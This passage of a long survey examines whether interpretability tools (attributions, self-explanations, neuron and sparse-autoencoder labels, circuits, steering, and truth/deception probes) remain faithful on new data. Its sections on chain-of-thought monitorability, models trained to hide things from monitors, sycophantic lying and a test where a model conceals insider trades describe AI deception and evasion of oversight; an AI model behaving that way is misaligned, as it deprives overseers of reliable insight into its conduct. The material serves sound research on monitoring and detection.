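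Small settings had large effects too. Integrated gradients needs a neutral starting input, which for BERT could be a text of padding tokens or of mask tokens. With one-token shortcuts, padding gave a precision of 0.79 on SST and 0.28 on IMDB, while masks gave 0.71 and 0.99. Someone who tuned this setting on SST would have chosen padding, which performed much worse than masks on IMDB.

Bastings and colleagues' version of InputXGrad sums the products for each token, which ranks tokens in the same order as averaging them. Both studies found this much worse for BERT than taking the L2 norm. For the LSTM, Atanasova and colleagues found the L2 variants more faithful, but Bastings and colleagues found that summing was better at finding most of the planted shortcuts.

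Planted shortcuts are an easy test in one respect, because a single cue determines the label, while a real classifier may combine many weak cues. A method that finds the planted token may therefore still miss subtler influences, though missing the token is a clear failure. Each of these results also comes from a single training run.

### Texts written after the training data

Language and subjects change over time, even when the task and the source stay the same. To see how this affects explanations, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) sorted six datasets by date in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. They trained BERT on the older texts and tested it on other texts from the same years, then on texts from two later periods. For FactCheck, where the model classifies stories as truthful or as misinformation, the training texts ended in May 2019 and the two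 later test periods ended in May 2020 and July 2021.

They used the five attribution methods from the earlier out-of-domain study and added LIME and two variants of SHAP. They divided each faithfulness score by the score for random highlights, so a ratio of 1 means the method did no better than random. They expected faithfulness to fall wherever accuracy fell. The table gives BERT's F1 and the comprehensiveness ratio for scaled attention, the method that held up best overall.

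| Dataset | F1, same period | F1, latest period | Ratio, same period | Ratio, next period | Ratio, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.1 | 85.5 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Short factual claims | 38.2 | 38.2 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 | 73.5 | 2.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Digital music reviews | 69.3 | 58.2 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| Pantry reviews | 69.6 | 68.1 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
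| Yelp reviews | 60.3 | 61.0 | 2.52 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

On digital music reviews, the model's F1 fell by 11 points, but its explanations kept most of their advantage over the random baseline. On FactCheck, the model was slightly more accurate in the latest period than in the period it was trained on, but its explanations lost almost all of their advantage over the baseline. Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beat the random baseline by a large margin in all settings, but their FactCheck figures are an exception.

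The usual way of testing would have hidden the problem. When Zhao and colleagues split stories from all the FactCheck years into training and test sets without regard to date, the ratio was 4.67. That model also had more training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but 4.67 is far above about 1.

The cause of the FactCheck result is unclear. The words that scaled attention highlighted changed from ones like "web", "site" and "published" to ones like "video", "social" and "post", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the explanations followed a real change in how misinformation spreads. They also trained a new classifier to reproduce BERT's predictions from the highlighted words alone. On FactCheck it did so almost perfectly in every period, so those words were evidently enough to give the answer. If many other words were too, removing any one group would change little, and no method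 could do much better than random. The ratio of 0.99 may therefore reflect repetitive evidence in the newer stories rather than wrong highlights. Either way, the test gives users no reason to trust those highlights over random ones.

Other methods changed in different directions. On digital music reviews, scaled attention's sufficiency ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.16, while GradientSHAP's rose from 0.77 to 0.82, still below random. GradientSHAP's sufficiency did not exceed random on any of the later texts. The two scores can also move in opposite directions for a single method. On Yelp, scaled attention's sufficiency ratio rose from 2.16 to 2.39 while its comprehensiveness ratio fell from 2.52 to 2.27, so whether its explanations became more or less faithful depends on which score is used.

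Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency in particular is untrustworthy on later texts and doubtful even on texts from the training period. They reasoned that if sufficiency measured faithfulness, a new classifier should best reproduce BERT's predictions when given the words selected by the highest-scoring method. Sufficiency scored InputXGrad above DeepLift, but on the later Yelp reviews the new classifier agreed with BERT about 80% of the time when given DeepLift's words and about 55% when given InputXGrad's.

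The conflict between the measures does not show which one is wrong. The new classifier was trained on fragments, so it could use information in the words DeepLift selected that BERT had not used. Agreement with the new classifier therefore shows what information those words contain, but not that BERT used it, as faithfulness requires. Sufficiency may also be distorted, because BERT was trained on full texts and may respond oddly to fragments.

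Select-then-predict models gave more orderly results. Zhao and colleagues tested HardKuma, FRESH and SPECTRA, which resembles HardKuma but always selects the same words for a given text. They advise relying on HardKuma or SPECTRA for later texts only if the model matched its full-text counterpart in its own period. On digital music reviews, HardKuma was within 2.3 points of its counterpart in every period. On Yelp, it scored 19.4 in its own period against its counterpart's 39.1, and it did no better later. The advice is useful because a developer can compare the two models before the later texts exist.

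FRESH with scaled attention stayed close to BERT on FactCheck, but on digital music reviews it dropped from 63.6 to 50.2, somewhat more than BERT's drop from 69.3 to 58.2.

Developers usually respond to such drift by retraining, which can change the explanations again. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, retrained a legal version of BERT on human-rights cases with an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its classification performance did not change, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations fell in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the drop came from adding the constraint, not from its content. A faithfulness score therefore applies only to the trained version it was measured on, even when the next version performs equally well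 on the same documents.

### Explanations that models write themselves

An attribution method follows the same procedure on every text, but a self-written explanation is model output, so its quality could vary by task, as the quality of the model's answers does. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested this in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* using what they call self-consistency checks, which require only sending the model text and reading its reply.

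In one example, a researcher asks a model whether a candidate with a biology degree is a good fit for a senior software job, and the model answers no. The researcher asks it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that the answer would be yes, and the model changes the degree to computer science. The researcher then shows the edited résumé to the model in a new conversation and repeats the question. If the answer is now yes, the explanation passes. The test uses a new conversation because in the old one the model might answer yes merely because the researcher had asked for an edit with that result.

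Such an edit is a counterfactual explanation. Madsen and colleagues also asked models to list the words they could not answer without (attribution), or to blank those words out themselves (redaction). For these two types, the researchers showed the model the text with the words blanked out and let it reply "unknown". The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

They tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of IMDB reviews, answering two sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages (bAbI and MCTest), and judging whether one passage follows from another (RTE). For the largest Llama 2 model, counterfactuals worked only on IMDB, while attribution worked only on bAbI and RTE. A user who had checked its counterfactuals on film reviews would have been wrong to rely on them for any of the other three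 tasks.

The most faithful type of explanation also depended on the model. For sentiment, it was counterfactuals for Llama 2, attribution for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon model. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of English and Hindi explanations suggests that the language matters too.

When a model fails a check, it may be unable to explain itself, or a different wording of the request might have worked, so Madsen and colleagues consider failures less informative than passes. They varied the wording for the largest Llama 2 model and found the same pattern. They also argue that even one natural wording that produces unfaithful explanations is a serious problem, because ordinary users do not try six versions of a question.

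A model can also pass these checks without explaining itself faithfully. If it blanked out the entire text, it would pass the redaction check, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. It might also pass because it imitates human judgement well enough both to classify a text and to edit it, with no access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues also tested only correct answers. If a model misread a positive review as negative and was then asked to make it negative, it could leave the text unchanged and pass. Excluding wrong answers avoids this problem, but it leaves out the cases in which a user may most need a faithful explanation.

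The models in this study are now old, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports more encouraging results. Faithfulness still needs to be checked on each task, because a better average can hide a pattern like Llama 2's.

### Written reasoning in newer models

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour, which is a narrower aim than fully explaining how the model reached its answer. They call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can detect such misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly.

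Newer evidence suggests that this may not last. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two indirect measures, which were how well a model solves problems when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also solved problems better without writing, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

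Both measures concern what a model can do, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might still write down its real reasons. But the measures suggest why faithfulness would depend on the task. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, some of the reasoning has to happen in the text, whereas the answer to an easy problem need not depend on the text at all. Results from hard problems would then be weak evidence about easy ones, and more problems would become easy with each stronger model.

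Other sources describe the same trend. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, collects evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be more able to work without written reasoning, and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its figures. It mainly compiles existing evidence, so it adds less than a new experiment would. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of models before release, and reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

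Developers have some control over this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three of the tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning.

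That last result matters because informative reasoning can still be unfaithful. A model could reach an answer before reasoning, state it in the first line and add a justification that had no effect on it, and the text would still predict the output perfectly. Evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning is closer to what faithfulness requires. The result also means that users can't apply a finding about one version of a model's reasoning to the next version without testing it again.

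### One method's record

LIME is one method whose results vary widely between studies. Atanasova and colleagues ranked it first for BERT on sentence pairs and last for the LSTM on film reviews. In the planted-shortcut tests, Bastings and colleagues found that it identified a single planted token in BERT at least 98% of the time on all three datasets, provided it could use 3,000 altered copies of each text. LIME's precision fell to between 0.59 and 0.88 when the token mattered only if another was also present. Zhao and colleagues found LIME no better than random highlights on Yelp reviews.

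These studies used different models, texts, settings and definitions of success, so it is impossible to say how much each difference affected the results. Anyone who picks a method from a published ranking has the same problem, since several of these things usually change at once. A high rank on one task is a good reason to try a method first on the next, but it is weak evidence that its explanations will be faithful there.

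## Neurons, features and circuits whose meaning depends on the dataset

A neuron's name, unlike an attribution score, is supposed to hold for every text the model processes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that naming a neuron after the texts that activate it most can produce a different name for each dataset.

### One neuron in three collections of text

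"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" first examines neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The text that activated it most had a different theme in each dataset, although the model was the same. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones reported events on a particular date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for song titles.

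To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a larger sample of Wikipedia, bringing the total to four corpora and 624,712 sentences. BERT places a special token at the start of each input, and they used the activations of the last layer's 768 neurons at this token to represent the whole sentence (its embedding). They also tested random directions, where a sentence's score is a sum of all 768 activations with randomly chosen weights.

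Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern, such as a topic or a similar length. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
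|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators did not see patterns in everything they were shown. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and there is no reason to expect a random weighting of 768 neurons to stand for a concept. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for that concept. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The numbers for each corpus are small. For example, only six neuron sets came from novels, and both annotators found a pattern in three of them.

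### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The explanation is partly geometric. Each sentence can be pictured as a point on a map, where similar sentences are close together and a neuron's activation is the distance east. Quora questions fill the south and Wikipedia sentences fill the north. The easternmost questions are close together, so they might all be about songs. The easternmost Wikipedia sentences are also close to one another, but far from the questions, and might all be about dated events. Both groups look coherent even if the neuron's activation has no meaning of its own.

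Suppose we divide each region into five strips from west to east and count the sentences about music in each strip. If they make up 2, 4, 7, 11 and 18% of the sentences in the southern strips, and 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12% in the northern ones, music is a global concept, because their share rises toward the east in both regions. If the northern figures were 5, 2, 6, 3 and 4%, music would be a dataset-level concept, whose direction has a meaning only among Quora questions. If music were a local concept, the sentences about it would form a cluster somewhere on the map, but no direction would lead to steadily more of them.

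Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test with 915 common tokens standing in for concepts. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into fifths by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose at every step or fell at every step. Chance alone would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time. They found one for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would almost never produce a trend in all four, so BERT seems to have some global directions. The tokens with the most trends were mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "she".

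They trace the illusion to three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's embedding which corpus it came from, so the corpora occupy different regions of the embedding space.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in any direction may simply be neighbours. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets overlapped by 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are low, so closeness may not be the whole explanation.

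The remaining cause is differences between annotators. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, so some patterns probably reflected the annotator more than the sentences.

A few odd sentences do not explain the illusion. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions took up 48% of all the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them, and even when they removed the most unusual 10%. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. The test with fifths suggests also looking at the whole range of activations, not only the top.

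### How much of this is specific to BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues fully analyzed only the last layer's embedding of the starting token, in a BERT model without further training. They looked informally at two earlier layers, which seemed to have the same problem, and left embeddings of individual tokens to future work. A single embedding for a whole sentence has to combine its topic, grammar and style, so the top-activating sentences can resemble one another in many ways. The finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons may therefore not hold for activations at individual tokens.

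*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons that promote a particular next word, in models that predict the next token, including GPT-2. One head activated the neuron for "number" in rankings such as "number one", and another activated it in phrases such as "passport number".

GPT-4 described when each attention head was active, based on 20 prompts, and then used the description to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. For the largest GPT-2 model tested, the average score was 0.575, only slightly better than the 0.5 or so expected from guessing, though some descriptions did much better. Both sets of prompts came from the same broad mixture of code, books and academic writing, so the scores don't show how well the descriptions would work in a new domain.

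Another possible weakness of naming a neuron after its top examples is that real text may activate the neuron only weakly. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, constructed artificial inputs to activate BERT's neurons as strongly as possible. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for each neuron's best real word, about 3% as much. They conclude that words are a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. But BERT never receives such artificial inputs in ordinary use, so a name based on real words could still predict how the neuron behaves on real text.

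### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder receives a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list of features *z*, from which it tries to reconstruct *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Dz*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the dictionary *D* is the direction for one feature. In the basic version, training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features.

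Researchers name the features much as they name BERT's neurons, except that a language model usually reads the top examples and writes the description. If each feature stood for one concept, a classifier that used only a few of them might ignore accidental regularities in its training data and work better on new data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that if both the correct rule and the learned rule depend on only a few features, the learned rule carries over to any data that match the training data on those features, however much the rest differ. The result therefore applies only when the features the classifier uses behave the same way on the new data.

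*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations with probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, using 113 classification datasets. For eight of the datasets, it also tested the probes on examples of a different kind, such as translations, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes trained on activations generally did better on these examples.

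One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French.

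In a new corpus, the sentences that most activated BERT's neuron 221 still shared a theme, but it was a different one. The living-room feature instead failed to respond to its concept in another language. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a more accurate name, but nobody could have learned that from English examples alone.

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested features on a safety task, detecting users who intend harm. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the probes on requests from other sources with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

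A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A single feature could not separate even the training examples well. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. A probe trained on the reconstruction *x̂* scored 0.002 lower than one trained on *x* on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data, so testing only on familiar data would have made the loss look negligible. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool.

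Their features did help find faults in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before comparing the probes, so the ordinary probe also benefited. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find similar faults, but they could find them with ordinary probes too.

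Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test how well an autoencoder divides activations into concepts, because even a perfect division might not help a probe that uses only a few features. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests the features are not the right concepts, and that the team changed its priorities partly because of other failures.

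Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to the test that Marks prefers. They asked another model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the most relevant. This raised AUROC on shifted data in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more. The descriptions may be part of the problem. One feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

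### Features that do carry over

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a feature of Gemma 2 that shows whether a question is answerable, using a reading-comprehension dataset where a question is unanswerable if the passage does not contain the answer. They then tested the best features on yes-or-no questions, equations with unknown variables, questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, and questions from another source that were similar to those in the original dataset.

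On the original dataset, the best features were correct about 80% of the time and an ordinary probe about 90%. Results varied on the other datasets. A few features matched the probe on the similar questions, and several did well on the equations. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the probe did badly on celebrities. Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well on the other datasets, but a search on the original dataset did not select them. Combining several of the selected features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on the others.

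The search may have found what the work on BERT calls dataset-level concepts. A practical response would be to search on several datasets at once and keep only features that work on all of them, although these could still fail on another dataset.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for features. Its classifiers used every feature, but only whether it was clearly active somewhere in the text. On most tasks, including detecting toxic messages and jailbreaks, they outperformed probes on the activations. Toxicity classifiers trained on English also worked in other languages, with F1 scores 15 to 20% lower than those of classifiers trained in the language itself.

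The comparison probably favoured the features, because it combined them over all tokens but gave the ordinary probe only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features combined in this way beat last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When they added a probe that could use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. Even so, the results across languages show that a set of many features can keep much of its usefulness where a single feature, such as the living-room feature, loses it. Gallifant and colleagues leave other changes of domain to future work.

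Other favourable results come from narrower settings. Heindrich and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which features for recognising questions about bioweapons transferred well between languages, though individual words are strong clues in that task. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that features did better than the original embeddings on unfamiliar data, but it studied models that process images.

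A sparse autoencoder can also help by showing that a text is unfamiliar. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model and its autoencoders on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active features. A user could treat an unusually high count as a reason to distrust the feature names on that text, since the count does not depend on the names being right.

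### Why features may fail on new combinations

A model can represent more concepts than it has activations by letting the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The concepts can still be recovered if only a few are active at a time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. In theory, a suitable nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 activations, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many models have about 4,000 activations per layer, which is enough only for the nonlinear method.

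They then simulated activations from known concepts and changed which concepts occurred together between training and testing. Training might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test paired 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. They replaced the part that computes the features with a procedure that solves each input from scratch, but this did not fix the problem as long as the procedure used the autoencoder's dictionary. With the correct dictionary, the same procedure was almost perfect, so the main fault was that the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions.

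Linear probes that were perfect on the original combinations could also fail on new ones, so probes that did well on harmful requests may not do as well after every change in the data. With real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a classical method that learns its own dictionary and solves each input separately outperformed one common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also note that autoencoders for a particular field, such as medical question answering, have transferred more reliably than general ones.

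In another simulation, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are real concepts. Simulated concepts may be harder or easier to recover than those of a real model, and nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check against.

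### Circuits on other prompts

To find a circuit, researchers often disable connections between a model's components and look for a small set of remaining connections that preserves performance on chosen prompts. The result can depend on the prompts, the measure of performance, and how large a drop in performance the researchers allow.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured the effect of the prompts with addition problems in Gemma-2-2B. Instead of deciding whether a connection *e* belongs to the circuit, Sun gave it a score:

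*c(e)* = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)]

Here *L* measures performance on a problem, and the average covers all problems of one type. Each of the two numbers in a problem has one to eight digits, and each combination of lengths is a type, so there are 64 types. Sun then ranked the model's connections, about 79,000 of them, for each type and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order.

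When a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as "the same circuit", the 64 types fell into about five families. For example, problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second. Gemma's accuracy on reversed pairs like 5,312 + 47 and 47 + 5,312 could differ by more than 20%, though a person who understood addition would treat them alike. Someone who studied the circuit for one type of problem could therefore be wrong about how Gemma solves another type, even though both are addition.

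When the required similarity was 0.4, all 64 types belonged to one family, which Sun takes as evidence that some components are important for addition in general. Earlier studies also found a common set of components behind models' arithmetic. Within each of the five families, the 200 highest-scoring connections overlapped heavily, and sometimes one type's circuit contained another's. Sun also cites Merullo and colleagues, who found that models reused parts of circuits on other tasks. So whether "the circuit for addition" exists depends partly on how much similarity the researcher requires.

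The correlations may understate the similarity, because most of the 79,000 connections probably have small effects and their ranking could be noisy. The correlations also do not directly measure how well a circuit found on one type of problem would work on another. A more direct test would be to keep only that circuit, disable the rest of the model, and measure its performance on the other types.

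Sun found that the consistency of a model's circuits also helped predict how well it generalised on logical expressions and sports questions, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning could make circuits more consistent. If a model's circuits are known to be inconsistent, a researcher has a reason to test each kind of prompt separately.

### Steering on new prompts

Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations, or amplifying a feature, while it processes a prompt. If the direction or feature is named correctly, only the expected behaviour should change, even on new prompts.

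*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features associated with refusing harmful requests made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several messages. But the model's scores on several general benchmarks fell, even when the inputs were safe. The features evidently affected more than refusal, and a test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed this. Suresh and colleagues altered directions linked to successful jailbreaks and report greater resistance without a loss of general reasoning ability, so such side effects may be avoidable.

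A direction that classifies well may still steer poorly. In the discussion where Marks raised his objection, another researcher recalled experiments in which the directions found by linear probes classified well but did not work for steering. In those experiments, subtracting the average activations for one class from those for the other gave a direction that worked for both classification and steering. This is only a brief recollection in an online comment, but it is a reason to test steering separately, on new prompts of the kind the model will receive and on ordinary prompts where its behavior should not change.

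## Truth and deception probes tested across domains

A model may state something false even though its activations contain the correct answer. If one direction in the activations represented truth, a probe could detect such statements on any subject, including subjects its users know little about. The probe would need only one small calculation on activations the model already computes, and it might catch a lie that leaves no sign in the text. But the direction would also have to represent truth outside the data used to find it.

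To train a linear probe, a researcher collects responses labelled honest or deceptive, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer, usually averaged over the tokens of the response. Each response then has a list of numbers *h*. Logistic regression looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

*P*(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The weights are the probe's direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the honest responses from those of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as the direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, *h* has 8,192 numbers. Many training sets have fewer examples than that, so many different directions can separate them perfectly, and these directions may disagree about new text.

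How well a probe must transfer depends on its use. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a moderately accurate probe can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it detects something that accompanies lying rather than lying itself. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some harmful goal needs a much more reliable probe.

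### One truth direction or several

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a general truth direction exists. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from activations whether a statement is true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers failed on changes as simple as negating a statement. Marks and Tegmark then reported directions that transferred between datasets, including to negated statements.

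*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) offers evidence that this transfer does not come from wording alone. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities, some negated, had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about translations, no better than guessing. The original probes had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama 2 models. But Azizian and colleagues found in 2025 that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which suggests several separate notions of truth.

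In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides can be right because a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (whether a described action is wrong). The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Some false statements contain "not", while others have a wrong number or name, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting negation.

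They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions on scientific and technical subjects and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. When the model gave the expert's answer, the response counted as a lie if it differed from the model's original answer and as honest if it matched. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. However, a model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind rather than lied.

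For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies because they went against what the user asked for, and false statements counted as honest.

On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, which is close to guessing. Probes trained on lying also did poorly on truth. One trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true statements as more deceptive than false ones.

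The labels help to explain the 0.28. In the inverted data, true statements are labelled as lies, so a probe that learned literal truth there would score 0 on ordinary statements, while one that learned whether a statement was what the user wanted would score 1. The actual probe did not consistently track either property.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain, including the two kinds of lying, as the best single-domain probe. One direction therefore works in all these domains, even though training on a single domain often fails to find it. So failed transfer between two domains does not prove that they share no truth direction.

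The joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would detect other kinds of lies. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

Finding narrow directions took more work, because a probe trained on one domain usually also picks up general ones. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, an existing test in which a model conceals illegal trades. They then removed directions that only some domains shared and trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere, much like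 the dataset-level concepts in the study of BERT's neurons.

To look for directions that only some kinds of truth share, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share some directions but not all.

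### Comparing two probes

Why do some pairs of domains transfer well and others badly? An obvious approach is to compare the directions of their probes. Ordinary cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For most pairs of domains it was near zero, even when transfer was excellent. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

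cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) · √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies from text to text and how the activations vary together. If all activations varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

The weighting matters because the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 independent directions. A probe's weights along the other directions therefore hardly affect its scores, but the ordinary cosine counts those weights fully.

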